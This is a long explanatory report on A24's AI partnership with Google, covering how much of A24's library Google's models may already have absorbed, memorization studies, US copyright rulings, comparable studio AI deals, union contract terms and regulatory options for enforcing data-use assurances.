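$$150 \times 2.5 = 375\ \text{minutes} \approx 6\ \text{hours},$$

or about 2% of the library's 300 hours. Those six hours are unusually rich, because an editor chose them to show the film at its best. They contain almost nothing of how a scene builds over several minutes.

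Fan uploads could fill some of that gap. YouTube's Content ID system compares new uploads with reference copies from rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video or leave it up and collect the advertising money. Many leave it up, so scenes from films stay on the site for years. Blocking a video later doesn't undo any training that Google has already done on it.

Reviews might be more useful to a developer than their short excerpts suggest. In a good video essay, for example, the narrator might show a shot and explain that the camera stays low to make a character look trapped. A studio's own files would be so valuable because they pair pictures with expert descriptions in much the same way.

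Google uses only a subset of YouTube's videos, so any single upload could easily have escaped. The chance is different for a film that appears in many uploads. If Google picked a share $p$ of all videos at random, the chance that it picked at least one of $n$ videos containing a given shot would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and 100 such videos, the chance is about 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%. The 1% is invented, and Google doesn't pick videos at random, since its filters probably favor well-shot footage and remove repeats. But a famous shot from a popular film appears in far more than 300 videos, so Google would miss it only by deliberately excluding it or by using a very small subset.

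Kane Parsons first made *Backrooms* as a series of short YouTube videos, starting in 2022, long before A24 released the film. The shorts are separate from the film in A24's library, and as an uploader Parsons couldn't opt out of Google's training. Google may therefore have trained its models on his shorts, although he has said he would make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could.

Website owners have somewhat more control than YouTube uploaders. They can use a setting called Google-Extended to stop Google from training Gemini models on what it crawls from their sites. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* describes the setting as covering future generations of Gemini, so it doesn't affect models Google has already trained. A24 could use it on its own site, but not on the thousands of others that carry its posters and press stills.

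YouTube rents and sells feature films, including A24's, so Google probably already stores complete, good-quality copies of many A24 titles. It would hold them under distribution contracts, which normally allow little beyond delivering films to customers. If Google does have these copies, it would mainly need permission to train on them. Nothing suggests that DeepMind has done so.

### What a model keeps from the films it learns from

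A model can retain a near-copy of one picture, a recognizable character, or a general style from its training data. It doesn't store that data as a collection of files, though, and most single examples leave no recognizable trace.

Researchers have measured near-copying most carefully in image models. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, selected 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. When many of the images for one caption came out almost identical, the researchers took this as a sign of memorization and compared them with the original. By their strict measure, the model had reproduced 94 of the pictures, or about 0.03%, even though they had chosen the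 pictures most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

They also tested Imagen, Google's image generator at the time, on 500 unusual pictures. It reproduced three of them, although each had appeared only once in the training data. Repetition makes copying much more likely, but it isn't necessary.

A looser definition of copying gives a higher figure. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion from ordinary captions and found that about 1.9% were strongly similar to a picture in its training data. They counted partial copies, such as the same object or background in an otherwise new image. These matter more for storyboards than exact duplicates do, because a panel could borrow the layout of a room from a film without anyone noticing.

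Film frames seem especially easy to recover from AI models. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Marcus and Southen got the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures very close to frames from well-known films, sometimes without naming the film in the prompt. They were looking for striking examples, so their work doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured the copying of content and of motion separately. Using prompts chosen to trigger copying, they extracted training videos from every open-source model they tested. A model could repeat a filmmaker's distinctive camera move with different people and scenery, and a check that compared only still frames would miss it.

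All of this suggests that Google's models are most likely to hold near-copies of A24's best-known images, such as a poster that appears on thousands of sites. An ordinary shot from the middle of a little-seen film is much safer. Google's removal of duplicates should reduce the danger further, since it targets repetition. (These experiments used older models, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of Veo or Omni on A24's films.)

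Removing duplicates does much less to protect characters and style. Fifty different stills of Michelle Yeoh in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* aren't duplicates, but a model trained on them learns what her character looks like. It can learn a director's lighting the same way. US copyright law can protect a distinctive character but not a style, so a director whose look turns up in other people's AI videos might have no legal claim. It would also be hard to know whether the model had learned that look from the director's films or from the many people who had imitated them.

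### What US courts have decided about training

Whether Google may train on films without asking depends largely on fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Three rulings from 2025 show how much the answer depends on the facts:

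| Case | What the company copied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February) | Summaries of court rulings, to build a rival legal search tool | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (June) | Books, to train the Claude models | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta (June) | Books, to train the Llama models | Fair use, because the authors gave too little evidence of harm |

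Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over pirated books. The judge in Meta's case, Vince Chhabria, stressed that his decision was narrow. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing work, but the authors suing Meta hadn't shown that this would happen to them. In their June rulings, both judges rejected the argument that authors are harmed simply by losing the fee they could have charged for training.

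These were decisions by trial judges about written work, and they don't bind other courts. Applying them to films is difficult for at least two reasons. The Anthropic ruling depended heavily on whether the company had bought its books or taken them from pirate sites. When a fan uploads a film scene to YouTube without the right to post it, Google is hosting the scene and has neither bought it nor taken it from a pirate site. The writers who sued Anthropic also didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, while the film studios do make that kind of claim about image generators.

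### The studios' lawsuits

Disney and NBCUniversal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025). The three companies also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes a video generator, alleging large-scale piracy. A24 is not among the companies Axios lists.

The two sides in the Midjourney case were still gathering evidence in the fall of 2026. On 29 September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a plan under which Midjourney must copy the images and videos used to train versions 4 through 8 of its model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). The lawyers will be able to search the data for the studios' films instead of guessing from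 what the model produces, but nobody outside Google has that kind of access to Google's data.

Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case, relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited when internet providers are responsible for their customers' copyright infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. This dispute is about who is responsible for the images users make, so even a complete win for Midjourney could leave open whether it was allowed to train on the films.

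### Disney's complaint to Google

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale" and copying a large body of its works, according to Whitwam (2025) in *Disney says Google AI infringes copyright "on a massive scale"*. Disney said it had raised the matter for months. Its chief executive, Bob Iger, told CNBC that "we felt we had no choice", according to eWeek's *Disney Warns Google Over AI Use of Its Characters*. That article also mentions Google-Extended and Content ID as ways for rights holders to manage their material. Neither would have helped Disney much with any films Google might already have used.

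Google removed the videos Disney had complained about, according to *Disney's Cease & Desist to Google* (Lybeert, 2026). An industry source told Lybeert that the letter also went to outside producers, to stop them from using Google's AI tools in their work for Disney. There is no public sign that Disney then sued Google. Removing videos that users made doesn't change the model, so the complaint left the question of training unanswered. Six months later, A24 took nearly the opposite approach and brought in Google's researchers to work with its filmmakers.

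### How much the assurance is still worth

Even if Google's models have learned from every A24 trailer ever posted, they would still have missed roughly 98% of the library's running time, as well as the clean copies and detailed shot descriptions that only a studio has. After the A24 deal, the Los Angeles Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google was willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars for permission to train on other studios' libraries. Some of that money would buy protection from lawsuits, and some might buy the right to let users generate famous characters. Even so, Google would be unlikely to offer so much if it already had everything it needed from YouTube. A24 therefore kept something valuable by withholding its films and its permission to train on them.

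Keeping A24's films out of the deal doesn't address what angered many of its critics. No Film School summarized their view as A24 lending its prestige to AI models that learned from independent artists' work without permission. The model can draw a panel of Mara's kitchen for a director because it has learned from an enormous number of other pictures. Illustrators, photographers and possibly storyboard artists made some of those pictures, and nobody asked their permission. Excluding A24's films may even strengthen the objection, since A24 secured a protection for its own work that these artists never got.

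The assurance therefore has some value to A24 as the owner of the films, but it is a very weak defense of the technology. The companies could easily have made a stronger promise that Google will not train on A24's films, whatever the source of the copies. The Next Web reported something close to this, but no one at either company is on record saying it. Such a promise would be more practical than it sounds, at least on YouTube, because Content ID already finds film clips inside other people's uploads. Google could in principle use the same matching to leave A24's scenes out of its training data. Stills and screenplays on other websites would be harder to catch.

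A24 has less reason to press for such a promise, or to ask what Google used in the past, now that Google is its research partner and owns some of its shares. Companies often give up claims over earlier conduct when they settle a dispute or sign a license, but nobody has reported whether A24 did so.

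## How have other film AI deals handled the films as data?

Some studios have agreed to let an AI company train on their films, one licensed its characters but reportedly forbade training, and Netflix bought an AI company. A24's reported terms are relatively cautious. But Google's earlier film projects suggest that tools offering close control over a picture sometimes have to be trained on the film they are used on, so a strict no-access rule could make it harder to build tools A24 wants.

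### Lionsgate and Runway

In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, made a deal with Runway, which makes AI video generators. Runway (2024) announced a new model "customized on Lionsgate's proprietary catalog", which has more than 20,000 titles. This is nearly the opposite of what A24 reportedly agreed to.

Under their deal, Lionsgate was to give Runway its library, and Runway was to train a version of its main model that only Lionsgate could use, according to TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?*, published about a year later. Rivals would not be able to use that version to generate shots in the style of *John Wick*.

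The companies' own wording was looser. *Runway Partners with Lionsgate in First-of-its-Kind AI Collaboration*, the joint press release from Lionsgate and Runway, describes the model as "exclusively designed" to help the studio and its filmmakers, while Runway's website uses "fundamentally designed". Both phrases describe the model's purpose without barring anyone else from using it. Runway also said it was considering ways to offer "these models as templates" to individual creators. It probably meant the method of building a custom model, since those creators would train their own, but a studio's lawyers would want "templates" defined.

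Two people familiar with the plan told TheWrap that one custom model built on Lionsgate's catalog couldn't support the large projects the companies had in mind. "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," one source said, adding that even Disney's was too small. An AI expert said a model used in production must handle thousands of different shots, so it needs as many examples as possible of muscles, physics and lighting.

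Runway was only fine-tuning a model it had already trained on other material, so the complaint about size is odd if taken literally. People at the two companies more likely expected too much of fine-tuning. It can teach a model what the nightclubs in *John Wick* look like, but it is a poor way to fix a model that renders body movement badly. A month before TheWrap's article, Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had told Vulture that he could have AI remake one of the studio's action franchises as a PG-13 anime in three hours.

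A24's library of about 200 titles is roughly a hundredth the size of Lionsgate's, though the comparison is loose because a series can count as one title. A library that small would be a strange choice if Google wanted footage to improve its models' general ability, which makes it easier to believe that Google agreed to leave the library out.

Lionsgate may also have lacked the right to hand over everything in its films. The entertainment lawyer Ray Seilie told TheWrap that every production has "a variety of interested rights holders". Lionsgate owns the *John Wick* franchise, for example, but Keanu Reeves might have a say in whether a model is trained on his face. A24 would have the same problem with its casts, so keeping the library out of the Google deal probably saved it a lot of legal work.

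Lionsgate told TheWrap that it was still pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned" and that the Runway deal wasn't exclusive. On 11 June 2026, eleven days before A24's announcement, Lionsgate and Runway expanded their partnership. Runway (2026) announced that Lionsgate had taken a stake in it and that the two would develop new projects together, starting with a short-form series based partly on existing Lionsgate properties. Lionsgate put no cash into Runway, according to Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio's IP*, and neither company appears to have disclosed what Runway got for the shares.

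In the 2026 announcement, Runway listed storyboarding, previsualization (rough versions of scenes made before the shoot) and finished shots as uses of its tools, but didn't mention the custom model. The companies may still use the model, but it no longer seems central to the partnership.

### Disney and OpenAI

In December 2025, Disney agreed to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 of its characters. The license also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but no performer's likeness or voice, according to Disney. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

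Disney didn't mention training when it announced its OpenAI deal. Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters* cited a Variety report that OpenAI could not train on Disney's material. In the legal analysis *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, Cherlow and Shraga (2026) write that the deal "explicitly stated" this restriction. But earlier in the article they write that Disney "reportedly" declined to authorize training, and they note that the full terms were never public. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI could "ingest" the characters, which sounds like training but is probably loose wording.

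In both this deal and A24's, the official announcement did not mention training, and the evidence for a restriction comes from trade press reports.

A model can draw Mickey Mouse without any new training on Disney's films. OpenAI could have given Sora reference pictures of him when a user asked for him, much as a storyboard tool uses a picture of a character. Sora had also probably learned what he looks like from its earlier training. Matthew Sag, a law professor whom Fortune interviewed, calls this the "Snoopy problem": a famous character appears in so many pictures that a model trained on a broad collection tends to learn it even if the developer doesn't want it to.

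So OpenAI had little technical need for Disney's films, and the ban on training mostly protected Disney's legal position. As Cherlow and Shraga point out, Disney could license its characters and still argue in its lawsuits against other AI companies that training without permission is illegal. A similar ban by A24 would keep more from Google, because hardly any A24 character appears on the web as often as Mickey.

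Disney's controls on what users could make were more detailed. According to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025), a joint steering committee was to monitor the videos for violations of a "voluminous brand appendix". Nobody has reported that A24 and Google have a joint committee to oversee outputs or data.

The arrangement collapsed before anyone could test it. On 24 March 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The companies hadn't finalized the deal, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*, and no Sora user had received the licensed characters. OpenAI dropped Sora for its own business reasons, so the collapse isn't evidence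 that a ban on training is unworkable.

### Custom models and licensed footage

By November 2026, Disney had decided to let another company, Adobe, build models around its characters. Disney will get generative models "tailored to its properties" from Adobe's Firefly Foundry service, according to Manfredi (2026) in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*. These models learn what characters, environments and visual styles look like. Disney's theme-park designers already use one to turn hand-drawn concepts into images.

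Disney therefore doesn't seem to object to training as such. It will let a model learn from its characters if the model is proprietary and made for Disney's own staff. That was also Lionsgate's original idea, though Disney is starting with narrower tasks than making a whole film.

A custom model of this kind is still built on a general model, and the studio has no control over what the developer used to train that general model. gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026) describes Firefly's training on licensed and public-domain content as Adobe's main selling point. However, Adobe acknowledged in 2024 that about 5% of the images it had used to train Firefly came from other AI generators, whose developers may not have licensed their own training data.

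Moonvalley, an AI company closely tied to the film studio Asteria, says it trained its video model, Marey, only on licensed footage. Google can't say this of its own video models, because it trains on YouTube videos and public web pages. If A24 had chosen a partner like Moonvalley, it could have answered the critics who accused it of lending its prestige to models trained on artists' work without permission.

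Licensing wouldn't have satisfied the critics who were worried about jobs, because a model trained only on licensed pictures can still do a concept artist's work. In the *Cartoon Brew* article *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, Lang (2026) contrasted Disney's growing investment in automation with its layoffs.

### Netflix and InterPositive

In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Its tools alter footage a crew has already shot. Affleck said in a video quoted by Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) that a filmmaker can use the tools to remove the wires from a stunt, reframe a shot, change the lighting or get a shot the crew missed.

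InterPositive's tools learn in two stages. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck writes that the company filmed its own "proprietary dataset" on a soundstage and trained its first model on it. InterPositive said it used no public or copy-protected material, according to TheWrap. A production then feeds in its dailies, the raw footage from each day of shooting, to create a "mini-model" for that film or series.

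Reports sometimes treat the two stages as one. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Production Startup* says that the model trains "solely" on one production's dailies, which can only be true of the mini-model. Affleck's descriptions also differ. In Netflix's announcement, he wrote that the company's models focus on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances", which fits the base model. In a video interview, he said the tool works because "it's trained on the character that the actor has already built", which fits the mini-model, the one an actor would probably worry about.

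Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap that creators adjust shots "using their own production's data". This suggests that each film gets a separate model, but Stone didn't promise that Netflix would never use one film's dailies to improve the base model. TheWrap also reported that Netflix would look to interested productions to help refine the technology, which Stone said would "help us continue to improve it". Those productions might only report faults, or they might supply footage for training.

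Keeping the films apart is technically easy. A common method of fine-tuning, called low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If $W$ is one of the base model's grids of settings, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner grids, and training changes only those two. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million settings. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the add-on has

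$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

settings, about 0.8% as many. A production could keep this add-on to itself and delete it when the film is finished. Deleting it would do nothing to the dailies, though, and anyone who kept those could train another model on them. InterPositive doesn't appear to have said which method it uses or how long it keeps footage.

Netflix has an advantage over A24 because it owns InterPositive, so the dailies a Netflix production supplies can stay inside the company paying for the film. A24 would be giving its dailies to Google, a business partner that sells AI to A24's competitors.

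Netflix also made assurances much like A24's. Stone said the tools are "not text to video prompts" and that Netflix wouldn't mandate them across its productions. A24's similar assurance about mandates did not come from a named executive.

InterPositive's technology is still largely unproven in public. Stone said in March that it wasn't ready for every production, and one person TheWrap spoke to, who regularly works with AI start-ups, had never heard of the company. Affleck has since used AI on *Animals*, a film he directed for Netflix, and praised it as "ethical" AI use in October, according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals*.

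### Google's earlier film projects

Google has already trained models on *The Wizard of Oz*, with the owner's cooperation. A new version of the film opened in August 2025 at the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue whose screen curves over and around the audience. The 1939 picture is almost square, so the team had to extend the sets far beyond the edges of the frame. It also had to generate parts of the actors' performances, because a character the original camera cropped out might now need to be visible throughout a scene.

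A general model could have filled in a plausible Kansas farmhouse that might not have matched the one in the film. Google says the team therefore fine-tuned Veo and Gemini on the film itself and on archival material, mostly from its production, including the shooting script, illustrations, photographs and set plans. The models could learn details of the characters and sets, and which focal lengths the crew had used for particular scenes.

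DeepMind's short films needed much less data. For *Ancestra* (2025), which Eliza McNitt made with DeepMind and Primordial Soup, the team based an AI-generated newborn on photographs of McNitt as a baby. For the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* (2026), directed by Connie He, DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned image and video models on paintings by the film's own artists, because written prompts couldn't reliably reproduce its unusual painted style. The artists also supplied rough animation to control how the characters moved.

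These projects suggest how a no-access rule would work at A24. A storyboard tool could learn a new film's look from its costume designs and location photographs, so a rule covering only finished films would allow this kind of fine-tuning. A rule covering all of A24's data would bar Google from doing it unless the contract made an exception.

A sequel would be harder. If A24 made another *Backrooms* film, a storyboard artist would check the first film to get the rooms right, and an AI tool would need frames from it for the same reason, but those frames are part of the library. A24 could fine-tune a model without showing DeepMind the film, or its artists could redraw the rooms and use the drawings as references. A project like the one at the Sphere would be harder still, because the old film is its raw material.

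A sketch or a few reference pictures may give close enough control for a storyboard without training a model on a film. But DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned models when they wanted a particular visual style. A24 is known for films with distinctive styles, so the researchers will probably want to fine-tune models for its work too.

### How the deals compare

The table covers the deals above and one of DeepMind's short films. The A24 row relies on press reports.

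| Project | Material for the AI company | Could it train on the material? | Who could use the resulting model? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway | The studio's library | Yes | Reportedly only Lionsgate | Reported technical and rights problems; Lionsgate took a stake in Runway in 2026 |
| Disney and OpenAI | A license for more than 200 characters | Reportedly not | The public, through Sora and ChatGPT | Ended in March 2026 before launch |
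| Disney and Adobe | Characters, environments and visual styles | Yes, for custom models | Disney's staff | Announced in November 2026; theme-park designers already use one model |
| Netflix and InterPositive | Each production's dailies | Yes, for that production's model | The production; wider use unclear | Netflix bought the company; tools still in development in March 2026 |
| *The Wizard of Oz* at Sphere | The film and its production archive | Yes | The project's team; later use unclear | Opened in August 2025 |
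| *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* | The artists' paintings and rough animation | Yes | The film's team; later use unclear | DeepMind finished the film |
| A24 and Google | Reportedly no finished films; production material unclear | Reportedly "not a data-training deal" | Not disclosed | No tool released by early December 2026 |

A24's reported terms for finished films are the most restrictive in the table. Disney's deal with OpenAI comes closest, but Disney licensed famous characters for the public to use, and A24 reportedly has not licensed anything similar.

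The work itself will probably look more like *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, with researchers and artists adapting a model to one film's designs. A24's reported terms allow that, at least in their narrower versions. They don't settle whether Google could keep the adapted model after the film is finished and use it in tools for other studios.

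## Who could check or enforce the assurances?

Only A24 could clearly hold Google to the reported limits on its films. Without a right to inspect Google's training records, A24 might never notice a breach. Hollywood's unions must be told about some training licenses, and US regulators can punish a company for misleading the public about data. Filmmakers and audiences have very little they can enforce.

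### The contract between A24 and Google

If Google broke a written term, A24 could sue for damages or ask a court to make Google stop. Damages would be hard to calculate. If Google trained a model on 20 A24 films without permission, nobody could say how much of the model's revenue came from those films, and A24 might not have lost any ticket sales. A careful lawyer would therefore write the remedy into the contract, for example a fixed payment or deletion of the model.

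A24 would also have to find out about a breach. Google trains its models on its own computers, and a finished model doesn't come with a list of its training data. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, but A24 would need specific grounds for suspicion to reach that stage. An audit clause would let A24 look at the records without suing. The contract is unpublished, and nobody has reported whether it has one.

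A24 may not want to enforce the assurances against a research partner that owns some of its shares. The two companies can also normally amend their contract whenever they both agree, so the current restriction wouldn't stop A24 from licensing its library to Google if it decided to do so next year.

Directors and fans can't normally enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it. US courts make an exception for outsiders if the parties meant to benefit them and let them sue, but business contracts often include a clause that rules this out. A director whose rough cut stays off Google's computers benefits from the restriction only incidentally. Copyright rarely helps either, because the studio usually owns the copyright in the films it produces.

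A director could get more protection from their own contract with A24. The director of the invented kitchen scene could make A24 promise not to give any AI developer the script, the raw footage, the rejected storyboard frames or the record of which frames the director kept, unless the director agrees in writing. A24 could still amend its deal with Google, but handing over that material without the director's written agreement would breach the director's contract. The director could sue A24 but not Google, so the contract should also require A24 to get the material deleted. Few directors have the leverage to negotiate these terms, and a storyboard artist hired for six weeks would have almost none.

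### What the unions negotiated in 2026

The unions for writers, actors and directors agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios. The new terms on AI training mainly require studios to tell the unions about certain licenses.

| Union | Training on members' work | Use of AI on a production |
|---|---|---|
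| Writers Guild of America (WGA) | Written notice of some paid licenses, and a meeting if the guild asks | Studios can't force writers to use AI tools |
| SAG-AFTRA (actors) | Written notice of some paid licenses, and a meeting if the union asks | Consent rules for digital copies of actors; bargaining over invented ones |
| Directors Guild of America (DGA) | Notice when an employer licenses a director's work for training | Employers must consult the director; the director controls AI-generated footage |

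The writers' contract is the easiest to examine, because WGA (2026) published the full text of the changes. A company must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work, for payment, to a "non-affiliated third party" to train a "public-facing commercially available" AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss issues including payment for the writers, but it can't veto the license.

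If A24 let Google train on the screenplay of the kitchen scene, it might not owe the guild notice, even if Google later put what it learned into a public product. Google's stake is probably too small to make it an affiliate, so the condition that the two companies be unaffiliated would be met. The payment condition is less clear, because Google bought shares and A24 gets to use DeepMind's research. The companies could argue that nobody paid for a license to the script. They could also argue that a storyboard model for A24's own directors isn't public-facing.

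WGA's *Know Your Rights* says the clause's duty covers licenses for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract mentions only "literary material". A studio that licensed a finished film could argue that the contract's narrower wording doesn't cover it. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* said the change made such licenses only "slightly more onerous".

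The guild has two other rights that may be more useful. It can ask for a meeting at least twice a year about a company's "use and intended use" of AI in developing and producing films, which would include storyboarding. It also keeps its right under labor law to request information it needs to enforce the contract's AI rules, so it could ask a studio whether any writer's script had reached an AI developer. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, though, so the guild might be unable to make public what it learns in them.

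mxdwn Movies reported A24's assurance that filmmakers are not required to use the tools. For writers, this assurance also has some legal force, because a contractual ban dating from 2023 prohibits forcing them to use AI.

The actors' clause on training licenses is almost the same, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). It covers performances in a film's pictures or soundtrack. Actors got firmer rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer. A producer can now make one from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the new contract extends the existing protections to these copies. Producers must also give access only to people with "a legitimate business need". If A24 fine-tuned a model on raw footage until it could reproduce an actor's performance, the union could ask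 why DeepMind's researchers needed access to it. It is less clear that the rule would cover a rough likeness in a storyboard panel that never appears on screen.

SAG-AFTRA's members approved the contract with 91.4% in favor, according to Screen Daily. The union gave up some leverage in return for the new terms, because it can't strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News pointed out. Until then it has to rely mostly on grievances and arbitration.

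### Directors' rights over AI

Directors made the clearest gains on creative control. DGA (2026) announced its tentative agreement on 12 June and listed "Director's control over AI-generated footage" among the highlights. DGA (2026) announced that members had ratified the contract on 26 June, the day A24 published its reply to angry fans.

DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for directors of television episodes, summarizes the new rule as "footage is footage," meaning that directors keep the same rights whether a camera or a computer makes the footage. Employers still can't use generative AI on a picture's creative elements without consulting the director, a protection that continues from the 2023 agreement, which has ended.

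The new rule covers footage, so it probably wouldn't apply to a storyboard panel until someone turned the panel into a shot. But the DGA guide to the preparation stage, when most storyboarding happens, says directors may take part in all creative elements "regardless of the technology used". A producer who had software storyboard an episode and gave the director the finished panels would have trouble complying. The guides cover television, but feature directors generally have at least as strong a claim to be consulted.

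Studios must notify the guild if they license a director's work for AI training, according to the Miami Herald. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, from the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes this as a transparency duty covering commercial AI systems. If the duty resembles the writers' clause, it could again fail to cover a private research model.

### Do the union contracts bind A24?

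A24 did not belong to the AMPTP in 2023, according to The A.V. Club's *Here are all the movies and shows that have been granted waivers*. The list of companies attached to the writers' 2026 contract doesn't name A24 either, but it consists largely of subsidiaries whose names few outsiders would recognize.

A24's films are probably still covered by the union rules, because independent companies that want union writers, actors and directors usually sign the same contracts separately, often through a company set up for one film. But if that company had signed the contract and A24 itself licensed the film to Google, lawyers could argue over whether A24 owed the union any notice.

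None of these three contracts covers storyboard artists, who depend on the 2024 IATSE agreement. That agreement's rule on AI prompts concerns displaced jobs, not training data.

### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its longstanding policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

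The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2018 the company said it would not apply face recognition to users' photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, most users had it on by default until April 2019 and couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop its face-recognition technology, and it kept photos it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

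Deleting the models mattered because deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with most of what it had gained from them. Similarly, if Google trained a model on a director's rough cut and then erased only the file, it would keep most of what it had gained from the footage.

A case over the A24 partnership would be much harder to bring. Everalbum made a specific statement to its own customers under its own name, whereas Google's post about A24 doesn't mention data. Sophia Shin did address consumers when she told Gonzalez's readers, through Wired, that A24 doesn't take its relationship with its audience "for granted", but the published parts of her statement contain no promise about films or training. Scott Belsky's remark about prompted generation came from a named executive, and Den of Geek attributed it to A24 itself in a subheading. A regulator might do the same, but the remark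 is a prediction about what future tools will look like, which is a poor basis for a deception case.

A statement from an unnamed source could count if the FTC showed that a company had authorized it. The agency can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, so it could look for the briefing notes without asking Rooprai and Chmielewski who their source was. Even then, "not an intellectual property or data-training deal" is vague enough that a company could defend it after almost any small use of data.

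The statement that Google gets no access to the library is specific enough, but it is not attributed to anyone. Complex's *Google Announces A24 Partnership to Develop AI Filmmaking Tools* even rewords it in the subheading as a prediction that Google will not access the library. If a reporter strengthened the wording, neither company is responsible for the stronger version. The unattributed assurances are therefore a very weak basis for an FTC case, though the agency could use them as supporting evidence.

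The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Some fans canceled their AAA24 memberships over the deal, so a false claim about data could plausibly have persuaded others to stay. If A24 had made that claim, A24 would be the obvious target, but the models would belong to Google, so the FTC would probably need a separate case against Google to get the models deleted.

The FTC may be reluctant to act. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, which suggests a lighter approach to AI companies, although that case wasn't about a broken promise. Private citizens can't sue under the federal law. California's unfair competition law allows private lawsuits, but only by people who lost money or property because of the practice they're suing over. An AAA24 member who renewed after reading a false claim might be able to sue for the price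 of the membership.

Google's published terms for its cloud customers and Flow users would be much easier to enforce than anything it has said about A24.

### Training-data disclosure laws

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of each model's training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, including Veo 3. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

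The summary follows a template in which developers report categories of data. For material licensed from rights holders, a developer states whether it has such licenses and for which types of media, but doesn't have to name the rights holders. For web pages, the developer lists the domains that supplied the most content. If Google trained a future model on all of *Civil War* under a license from A24, it could report only that it had licensed video. It might already report that because of another deal, so the summary could be the same with or without the film.

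Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family fits this pattern and names no films. The Commission can demand more documents from Google than the public sees, but its role is to enforce the AI Act, not a private promise to A24.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems that they make available to Californians. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and the period when the developer collected the data. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court.

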